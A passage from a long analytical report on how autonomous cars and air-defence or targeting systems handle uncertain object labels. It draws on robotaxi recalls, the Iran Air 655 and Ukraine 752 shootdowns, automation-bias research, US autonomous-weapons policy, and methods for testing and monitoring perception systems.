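Zoox's preliminary view was that neither fault was a defect, because such situations were unlikely and the harm was low, which is an argument from expected loss. Zoox filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position" and reported no cases of either fault after April 2024.

A car that reacted to every remote possibility could hardly drive. Suppose it passes 1,000 objects, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being a pedestrian in its path. With the original costs, the expected total is 1,000 for continuing past all of them, about 5,000 for slowing for each and about 30,000 for braking hard for each. Under the rule, the car should continue, even though on average one of the objects is a pedestrian. Many people would find that unacceptable. The remedy is better evidence, since a sensor that distinguishes the one pedestrian from the other 999 objects prevents most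 of the harm from both collisions and unnecessary slowing or braking.

The planner can account for the traffic behind when deciding when and how hard to brake. Suppressing braking is a poor substitute for this, as Uber's one-second delay showed. With a motorcycle close behind, the planner should start slowing earlier and more gently, and brake hard only at a higher probability that the object is a hazard.

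### A pole, a flood and a cloud of smoke

Several recall filings describe cars that had detected a hazard, or at least a possible one, and then did the wrong thing. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

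- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the mistake was in the penalty for hitting the pole, and a better class probability might not have helped. If a planner sets that penalty at 2 instead of 1,000, the expected penalty for continuing is at most 2, even when the pole is certainly there. That is less than the penalty of 5 for slowing down. Waymo changed both the software and the map in all 672 vehicles. A hard edge on the map can keep the car away from the pole whatever the pole's damage score.

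On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The water was too deep to cross. The system had acted on the dangerous hypothesis by slowing down, but that is useful only if it leaves time to stop. Suppose driving slowly into a deep flood carries a loss of 800 and stopping carries the same losses as hard braking did on the dark road. With a 12% chance of a deep flood, the expected loss is 5 + 0.12 × 800 = 101 for proceeding slowly and 26.5 for stopping.

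The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's interim remedy keeps its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is more likely. This avoids the decision but rules out some trips. As of the May filing, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

Smoke can hide the evidence a vehicle needs to classify a scene. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) attributes the event to software that may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events, and by July 15 it had updated all 105 affected vehicles.

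A car can drive safely near smoke without classifying anything inside it, as long as it can stop within the distance it can see. If it can see 10 metres ahead, takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², its speed should be no more than about 9 m/s, or 20 mph. The software still has to detect that its view is blocked, because an empty list of objects could mean either a clear road or smoke hiding whatever is there.

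### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones led to two recalls in five months. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is an error in weighing risks, because a car that leaves its lane to avoid one hazard must also consider the danger to workers in the next lane.

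The remedy improved recognition and changed the priorities. It also made the car slow down when the system detects that it "may be" in a construction zone. This follows the dark-road rule, because the car acts on the possibility without waiting for the label. Freeway trips resumed from June 25, and all 3,871 vehicles had the new software by June 29.

The problem returned when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least eight times between October 1 and November 6, according to the NHTSA recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 6, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes marked closed with cones.

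The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused on first encountering such a roadblock and staying behind the police car. Staying behind would have been a good first move for the robotaxi too. It is safe whether the officers are clearing debris, protecting a crash scene or only slowing traffic, so the car did not need to identify the reason first.

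California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. On November 19, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo is still working on the remedy and that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. For now, the safeguard is to restrict where the cars drive, as it was with flooded roads.

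These counts show that the June remedy was not enough, but not whether it reduced the rate of such errors, because that depends on how many freeway miles the cars drove. Slowing down in a possible construction zone makes a collision less likely and less severe, but it does not keep the car out of the closed lane. The car also will not slow down if the system gives "construction zone" a probability near zero.

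Waymo's other recall that day concerned police directing traffic by hand. In one case, a car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Losing sight of the officer is very weak evidence that the instruction has ended. If the last signal was to stop, the safe course is usually to remain stopped until the officer comes back into view. Waymo had completed the software update for this fault on November 6.

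### Holding fire or firing

In air defence, both of the main actions can kill. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 20 people, an interceptor stops nine missiles in ten, and firing at an aircraft kills everyone aboard. Let p now be the probability that the object is a missile. Counting only deaths:

| If it is not a missile, it is | Expected deaths from holding fire | Expected deaths from firing | Fire if p is above |
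|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly fighter with a crew of two | 20p | 2(1 − p) + 2p = 2 | 0.10 |
| An airliner with 200 people | 20p | 200(1 − p) + 2p | 0.92 |

At p = 0.5, holding fire leads to 10 deaths on average. Firing leads to 2 if the alternative is the fighter and 101 if it is the airliner. Even a small probability of an airliner can change which action is better. With 85% for a missile, 10% for a fighter and 5% for an airliner, firing leads to about 12 deaths on average and holding fire to 17. With 5% for a fighter and 10% for an airliner, firing leads to about 22, so holding fire is better.

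Errors in combining evidence matter just as much. In the return-corridor example, treating descent and position as independent raised the estimated chance of a missile from 1.4% to 11%. If the alternative is a two-person fighter, firing is narrowly better at 11%, with 2 expected deaths against 2.1 from holding fire. At 1.4%, holding fire is better because its expected deaths fall to 0.3.

A wrong decision can do harm beyond the deaths it directly causes. A missile that destroys a battery's radar leaves everyone the battery protects exposed to the next attack, and shooting down an airliner can widen a war. Commanders can disagree about how serious these harms are even when they agree on every probability.

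Delay is often the best option if the battery has time, but it may leave the crew with only one shot instead of two. One shot lets 10% of missiles through, while two independent shots let through only 1%, so losing the second shot adds 1.8p expected deaths. If the delay reveals half of the friendly fighters in time, it prevents 1 − p expected deaths, and waiting is better as long as p is below about 0.36. If the alternative is an airliner, waiting is better as long as p is below about 0.98. But if the delay uses up the last chance to intercept, waiting is the same as holding fire.

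Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but a crew facing a ballistic missile in its last seconds of flight cannot wait for a better label. People on the ground can still take cover. Like slowing down on the dark road, this protects them if the threat is real, and it does no harm to a friendly aircraft. A battery that may be the target of an anti-radiation missile can also switch off its radar, but some of these missiles can still hit the radar's last known position, and the battery cannot track other threats while its radar is off.

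## Human review of machine labels

A delay before firing helps only if a sensor or a person tests the label during that time. To catch a wrong label, a human reviewer needs to know which other classes fit the object, the evidence for each, how old that evidence is and how much time remains.

A single label on a screen hides all four. Suppose a ship's air defence system is tracking an approaching aircraft:

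| | Ordinary display | Display for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Hostile aircraft | Hostile aircraft 0.60, airliner 0.38, friendly aircraft 0.02 |
| Evidence | – | No reply to encrypted IFF, which fits both leading classes; course towards the ship |
| Age | – | Altitude reading 40 seconds old |
| Time | – | 90 seconds until the last chance to fire |

With the ordinary display, the reviewer can only agree or disagree with the machine's label. The fuller display shows that the choice is between a hostile aircraft and an airliner, and that another IFF challenge won't settle it. A new altitude reading might, and there is still time to take one. An airliner climbing at 2,000 feet per minute gains about 1,300 feet in 40 seconds.

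### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew of the Vincennes mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after it took off, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner.

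The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data, so the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), could compare the crew's reports with the measurements. Crew members had told the captain that the aircraft was descending, but the recordings showed a steady climb. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already repeated this error in public, along with two others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*:

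| | Crowe's first account | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Path | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The crew did consider whether the aircraft was an airliner. It was answering IFF challenges with a civilian code, and someone in the control room called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain acknowledged the remark. A petty officer looked for the flight in a timetable but missed it.

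The crew dropped this hypothesis after an operator reported a brief reply in a military mode, with a code they associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had left the system set to receive replies from the airport instead of following the airliner, so the reply may have come from another aircraft on the ground. The inquiry found that from then on, crew members distorted the data in an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario".

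One reversed observation can outweigh a lot of good evidence. If 95% of departing airliners are climbing at that point but only 5% of attacking fighters are, a climb favours the airliner 19 to 1 and a descent favours the fighter by the same ratio. Reporting a climb as a descent therefore shifts the odds towards the fighter by a factor of 361 (19 × 19).

The captain had less than four minutes to decide, and the ship's large screens did not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive readings on a small display. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, based on leaked findings, reported that the investigation blamed the crew. That conclusion is only partly convincing, because Aegis measured the altitude correctly but did not display the trend, so people under attack had to work it out. When Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci released the findings,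 he said the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### Ukraine International 752

In Tehran in 2020, the measurements themselves were misleading. Early on January 8, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left the city's international airport, killing all 176 people aboard.

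According to the final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (2021), the unit had moved and its crew had not properly realigned the system with north, so its directions were wrong by about 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the required permission, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft.

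An airliner was an obvious alternative so close to an international airport, and civil controllers knew about the flight. But on the unit's screen, the object was in the wrong place and flying in the wrong direction for a departing airliner. At a range of 10 kilometres, a bearing error of 107 degrees shifts an object's displayed position by 2 × 10 × sin 53.5° ≈ 16 kilometres.

To expose the error, the operator needed evidence that did not depend on the alignment, such as the aircraft's climb or a picture from another radar. The crew could also have checked the system against any aircraft whose position they knew, since the error would have shifted its reported position too.

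The misalignment account relies largely on information from the Iranian military. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report did not explain the underlying causes. A separate Canadian forensic team (2021) found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but blamed Iranian authorities for a series of failures, including leaving the airspace open.

### Accepting a wrong label

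The Vincennes crew misreported correct data from a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had only gauges, while others also had an automated aid. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

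In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews followed wrong automated recommendations and overlooked problems as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

Professional experience offers reviewers some protection against wrong machine labels. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign a standard category to breast images after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 main images.

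| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A reviewer who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70% of those images. Going by the table, with the same mix of right and wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists would have been right on about 71% and the inexperienced ones on about 62%. Reviewers can make a system less accurate by overruling correct labels as well as by accepting wrong ones. However, the categories involve some judgement, so not every disagreement is a clear error.

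Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Brief training might therefore make operators trust an AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

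People do not always follow advice more readily when it comes from a machine. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. Their first two experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants, did not find that people followed the algorithm more. This does not show that people catch wrong advice, because they may defer to a human expert just as readily.

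Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that wrong algorithmic advice harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before making their own. If time allows, reviewers could choose a class before seeing the machine's label.

Without such precautions, a reviewer's approval adds little evidence that a label is correct. If reviewers approve 98% of correct labels and 65% of wrong ones, their approval multiplies the odds that a label is correct by only about 1.5.

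### Showing people a prediction set

A prediction set shows the reviewer that there are alternatives. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports a large online experiment on whether this helps. Participants labelled images using a single machine label, a fixed number of top labels or a conformal prediction set, whose size varies with the model's uncertainty. On easy images, people shown prediction sets were no more accurate than those shown the other displays, and sometimes less accurate. Prediction sets had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

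*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell and colleagues, 2024) mainly compares conformal sets with fixed-size sets that have the same coverage. In its preregistered randomized trial, people were more accurate with the conformal sets. This supports varying the length of the list of possible labels, but it does not show that a list is better than a single label.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) reports an image-labelling study with 2,751 participants. People who had to choose a class from the prediction set did better than people who could ignore the set and choose any class. Such a restriction would be dangerous in air defence, because a reviewer who recognised an airliner could not label it as one if "airliner" was missing from the set.

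These participants labelled ordinary pictures, and their own lives were not at risk. The experiments support showing alternatives when the classifier is uncertain or the object is unfamiliar, but they do not establish that a longer list would help a crew that has a minute to decide.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have a structured method for keeping alternatives open. Richards Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) at the CIA to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst lists the hypotheses, marks each item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and looks for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. For the aircraft approaching the Vincennes, a simple version might look like this:

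| Evidence | Attacking F-14 | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Took off from Bandar Abbas | Consistent | Consistent |
| No answer to radio warnings | Consistent | Consistent |
| Brief reply with a military code | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Flight inside the civil corridor | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Steady climb | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The first two rows do not help to separate the hypotheses, although both can seem threatening. The other three favour the airliner, which has one inconsistency to the F-14's two. But if the analyst enters "descending", as the crew reported, the count reverses in favour of the F-14, because ACH cannot correct a false observation. Unlike Bayes' rule, simple counting also gives every item the same weight and ignores base rates.

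Experiments have given little support to analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner et al., 2008) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in people without professional experience of analysis. *The efficacy of ACH in mitigating serial position effects and confirmation bias in an intelligence analysis scenario* (Whitesmith, 2019) found no significant reduction in confirmation bias.

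In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not. The task's correct answer was a set of probabilities. Evidence that ACH reduced bias was mixed, and the method may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Analysts trained in ACH also skipped some of its steps, so the experiment tests how people use the method more than the full procedure Heuer described.

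*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) appears to draw on the same analysts, so it is not independent confirmation. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the control group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's answers to obey the rules of probability, and then averaging across analysts, worked much better than ACH and cut the mean error by 61%. Software could adjust and average several reviewers' estimates in the same way, provided the reviewers made them separately.

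### The dispute over AI targeting

Witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The strike on the school in Minab had made this concern concrete.

The US military reportedly carried out about 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. If one team had reviewed them all in that time, it would have had under a minute and a half per attack, while 50 teams dividing the work would have had 72 minutes per attack. Planners may also have reviewed many targets before the campaign began, so the rate of attack alone does not show how long anyone spent on a target. A useful record would include the time spent and the number of targets the reviewers rejected.

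*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines an earlier use of AI in targeting, the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses computer vision to find people and vehicles in images and video. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that Maven reached a base used by US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

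The rise in harm after Maven arrived is weak evidence that Maven caused it. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is still classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without them. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. The rise could reflect more strikes, looser rules, the software or a combination. Anyone who says the technology has already made strikes safer needs the same missing records to prove it.

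During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The label "vehicle" was correct, but the decision to attack depended on whether the people inside were a threat, and the label contained no evidence about that.

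According to a 2018 US government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), automated identification and tracking can also let weapons strike military targets more accurately, with less risk to civilians. That is plausible where a machine distinguishes objects better than a tired crew. Aegis, for example, measured the airliner's climb more accurately than its operators reported it. But the claim is about what the technology can do, and it needs evidence from actual strikes.

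An article in War on the Rocks argues that the important human judgement comes before deployment, when an accountable person authorises force. It objects that the phrase human "in the loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. On this view, autonomous weapons could operate where an enemy has cut communications. Relying on judgement before deployment works best when the target and its surroundings are unlikely to change after launch. If an airliner enters the area, either someone must have foreseen it or the weapon must recognise it.

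### What US policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require a person to control it manually or approve each target. The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, though covered systems normally need senior approval before development and again before fielding.

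In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. The US government has defended this vagueness by arguing that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation.

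Two other rules in the directive bear more directly on reviewing labels. A weapon's interface must be "readily understandable" to trained operators, and a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operators intend must stop or get further input from them. Neither rule requires the interface to show alternative classes or the age of the evidence. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear whether it covers much of the software used to select targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software leading to a strike as a weapon system.

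On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by September 3, and reviewed every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hurried revision and asked what would protect people if the new version shortened testing or reduced the role of operators' judgement. No updated directive appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest published version.

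Congress may write the standard into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on June 10, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds specific requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The targeting records could show investigators which alternatives a system had evaluated, but this information would help an operator only if the system displayed it before the weapon fired.

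## Measuring whether the safeguards work

The Senate's draft bill would have the Pentagon collect reports of failures and near misses, but those reports come only after a system is in use. To find dangerous errors earlier, engineers have to test for them. Average accuracy is a poor guide to these errors because it mostly reflects how well a system handles common objects. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

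### Weighting errors by their cost

Suppose two classifiers each label the same 1,000 objects, 20 of which are pedestrians. As on the dark road, continuing towards a pedestrian costs 1,000 and braking hard for something else costs 30:

| | Cost of each | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians labelled as something else | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Other objects labelled as pedestrians | 30 | 5 | 40 |
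| Accuracy | – | 98.5% | 95.9% |
| Total cost | – | 10,150 | 2,200 |

Classifier A makes 15 errors and B makes 41, but A's total penalty is nearly five times as high because it misses half the pedestrians. The penalties are invented, but A ranks worse under any penalties that treat missing a pedestrian as more than about four times as bad as braking needlessly.

A also has the higher F1 score for pedestrians, 0.57 to 0.48. The guidebook warns that F1 gives false alarms and misses equal weight, though they are seldom equally important in a real mission. Calibration error and risk-coverage curves have the same weakness if they count all wrong labels equally.

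Even a separate penalty for each kind of classification error is a coarse measure, since missing a pedestrian on the pavement may do no harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore distinguishes missed objects in general from those that lead to a collision, and argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only when a miss would lead to a collision.

### How many clean trials are enough

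A short test may contain no rare failures. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n × p ≈ 3. So if n trials produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 in total if one trial fails.

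At ten frames per second, a camera records 300,000 frames in a little over eight hours. If each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, those frames show only 6,000 encounters. Successive frames are not independent, so it is safer to count encounters. If there are no failures in all 6,000, the rule of three supports only the claim that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 2,000 encounters. Even that estimate is optimistic if the team filmed the same 60 people repeatedly.

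The same problem affects how engineers divide their data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find runways in images from landing aircraft. They kept all images of each runway together when splitting the data into training and validation sets, because a random split would have put near-copies of training images in the validation set.

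A long test distance can also make a system seem safer than it is. Aslam and colleagues recall that in 2016, after successful tests over 200 million kilometres, Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a white-sided lorry turning across its path under a bright sky. By the rule of three, 200 million kilometres without such a crash would support a rate below one per 67 million kilometres, which does not rule out a crash. The distance also does not show how often the cars had met a white lorry against a bright sky.

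### Testing the complete chain

A classifier can pass its own tests and still be part of a dangerous system, as when Uber's software threw away an object's earlier positions. A test of the complete chain, from sensor to brakes, has four parts:

1. Replay sensor recordings of accidents and near misses at their original speed, so that processing delays count.
2. Repeat each replay with one sensor degraded at a time, for example by blurring the camera image, removing half the laser returns or delaying the radar by 0.2 seconds.
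3. Insert rare objects, such as a horse or a hanging chain. Real objects on a test track are better than pasted images, which have unnatural edges.
4. Record every class probability, the result of every plausibility check and the planner's action at each moment.

Degrading a single sensor can reveal whether the plausibility check relies on the same input as the classifier. If blurring the camera image produces a wrong label and also makes the check accept it, the check shares the classifier's weakness. Engineers should also degrade sensors together, since heavy snow can affect the camera and the lidar at once.

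The record also shows how early the true class entered consideration. Suppose two systems replay an incident in which a car travelling at 20 m/s hit a pedestrian:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Final label | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| "Pedestrian" becomes the top class | 1.2 s before impact | 1.2 s before impact |
| Probability of a pedestrian rises above 0.005 and stays there | 1.3 s before impact | 4.0 s before impact |
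| Distance left at that moment | 26 m | 80 m |

With the dark-road costs, slowing down becomes better than continuing at a probability of 0.005. The car needs 29 metres to stop, so only system B prompts the planner to act in time. The two systems would score the same on a test of the final label.

This measure is easy to cheat. A system that gave every object a 1% chance of being a pedestrian would always consider the true class early, and the car would slow down for everything. The test therefore also has to include ordinary drives, on which engineers count how often the car slows down needlessly.

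### What runtime monitors catch

A runtime monitor runs alongside a detector and raises an alarm when the detector's output may be wrong. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor that looks for missed objects, which a check on the detector's output cannot examine. The monitor summarises the activity inside a lidar detector over four successive frames and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead. The test used 6,019 frames from 150 driving scenes, none of them used for training. The detector had missed something in 15% of the frames.

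The table converts the results to 1,000 frames, of which about 153 contain a miss:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 76 | 203 | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 122 | 425 | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 137 | 544 | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 145 | 643 | 18% |

Random alarms would be correct 15% of the time, so an alarm at the highest setting carries little information. The monitor still did better than one based on low confidence scores, which performed worse than chance, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top score. Using four frames instead of one cut the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 82% to 76%. The monitor's final network runs in less than a fifth of a millisecond, and Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supporting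 signal that needs little computation but cannot ensure safety alone.

Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for their runway detector. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle fit a normal approach. Another looks for images with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges, and the third compares the detector's internal signals with those from its correct detections. The results cover 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways, as shares of all images:

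| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Approach | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unusual image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught almost half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and 18% of the images they accepted still had errors, compared with 20% without any monitor. The internal-signals monitor alone gave almost the same error rate among accepted images while rejecting only 11%. Some rejections of correct results are expected, because the approach monitor enforces the conditions the detector was built for, whether or not the detector is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for safety-critical use.

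They also degraded the images in steps. Heavy artificial fog raised the detector's error rate to 29%. The unusual-image monitor caught nearly all of these errors, but only because it rejected 95% of the images. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of images, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors. Averaging over all kinds of damage would have hidden this difference in how many errors the monitor caught.

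### Simulation and the developer's own replay

Simulation lets engineers repeat situations that would be too dangerous or too rare to stage, but the Department of Defense's guidebook warns that a learned model can react to details that people would ignore. If the simulator leaves out such a detail or gets sensor timing slightly wrong, the model may behave differently in the real world. Engineers can compare the simulation with live tests, but these usually cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. The runway experiment has this limitation too, since the team used only the generated images in its dataset and not the real footage.

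Replay is also limited because the recording doesn't change when the new software drives differently. If the new version brakes two seconds earlier than the original car did, every later frame shows the scene from farther ahead than the car would have been. From then on, a simulator has to generate the sensor data and estimate how other road users would react.

After an accident, the developer knows which object the software has to recognise, so results such as Uber's simulation of its repaired software are weaker evidence. In a more convincing test, an outside body would first confirm that the old software still hits the pedestrian in the simulator. Testers would then vary the lighting and the pedestrian's speed and clothing, and run the new version on ordinary drives to count false alarms. Engineers also need to keep counting errors after release, as Waymo's repeated entries into closed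 freeway lanes showed.

### What the car standards require

International standards cover different causes of perception errors. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a camera detector that cannot recognise people in glare. Aslam and colleagues point out that both assume a complete specification to test against. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian might look like, so developers of learned detectors rely heavily on training examples instead.

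ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in production road vehicles. According to ISO (2024), it covers inadequate outputs as well as faults, but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to a stop-sign detector. The maker has to define the conditions in which the detector will operate, trace its safety requirements to their source and give every test a pass mark. If the detector meets its requirements in only some conditions, the maker has to tell the team responsible for the larger system.

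The standard lets the manufacturer set the thresholds for passing. In Hawkins's example, the detector must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames, a requirement based on braking distances and the number of frames the car needs. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. A manufacturer whose car has different brakes or a different planner could justify other thresholds.

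It matters whether the 95% refers to frames or signs. At 20 m/s, a car covers 80 metres in four seconds, or 40 frames at ten per second. Missing 5% of frames could mean missing every sign in two of its 40 frames, which is harmless, or missing one sign in 20 completely. Hawkins starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, so a careful maker would also test that number directly.

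### What is public about military testing

The US military publishes many of its test rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires independent test data that testers withhold from the developers and that includes examples unlike the training data. Testers must also evaluate the model inside the complete system, with its human operators, and assess the consequences of possible errors. This is stricter in some ways than Hawkins's example, which calls for separate people to create the final test data but does not require them to hide it from the developers. However, according to the guidebook, there were still no published procedures or standards for validating machine-learning models as of February 2025.

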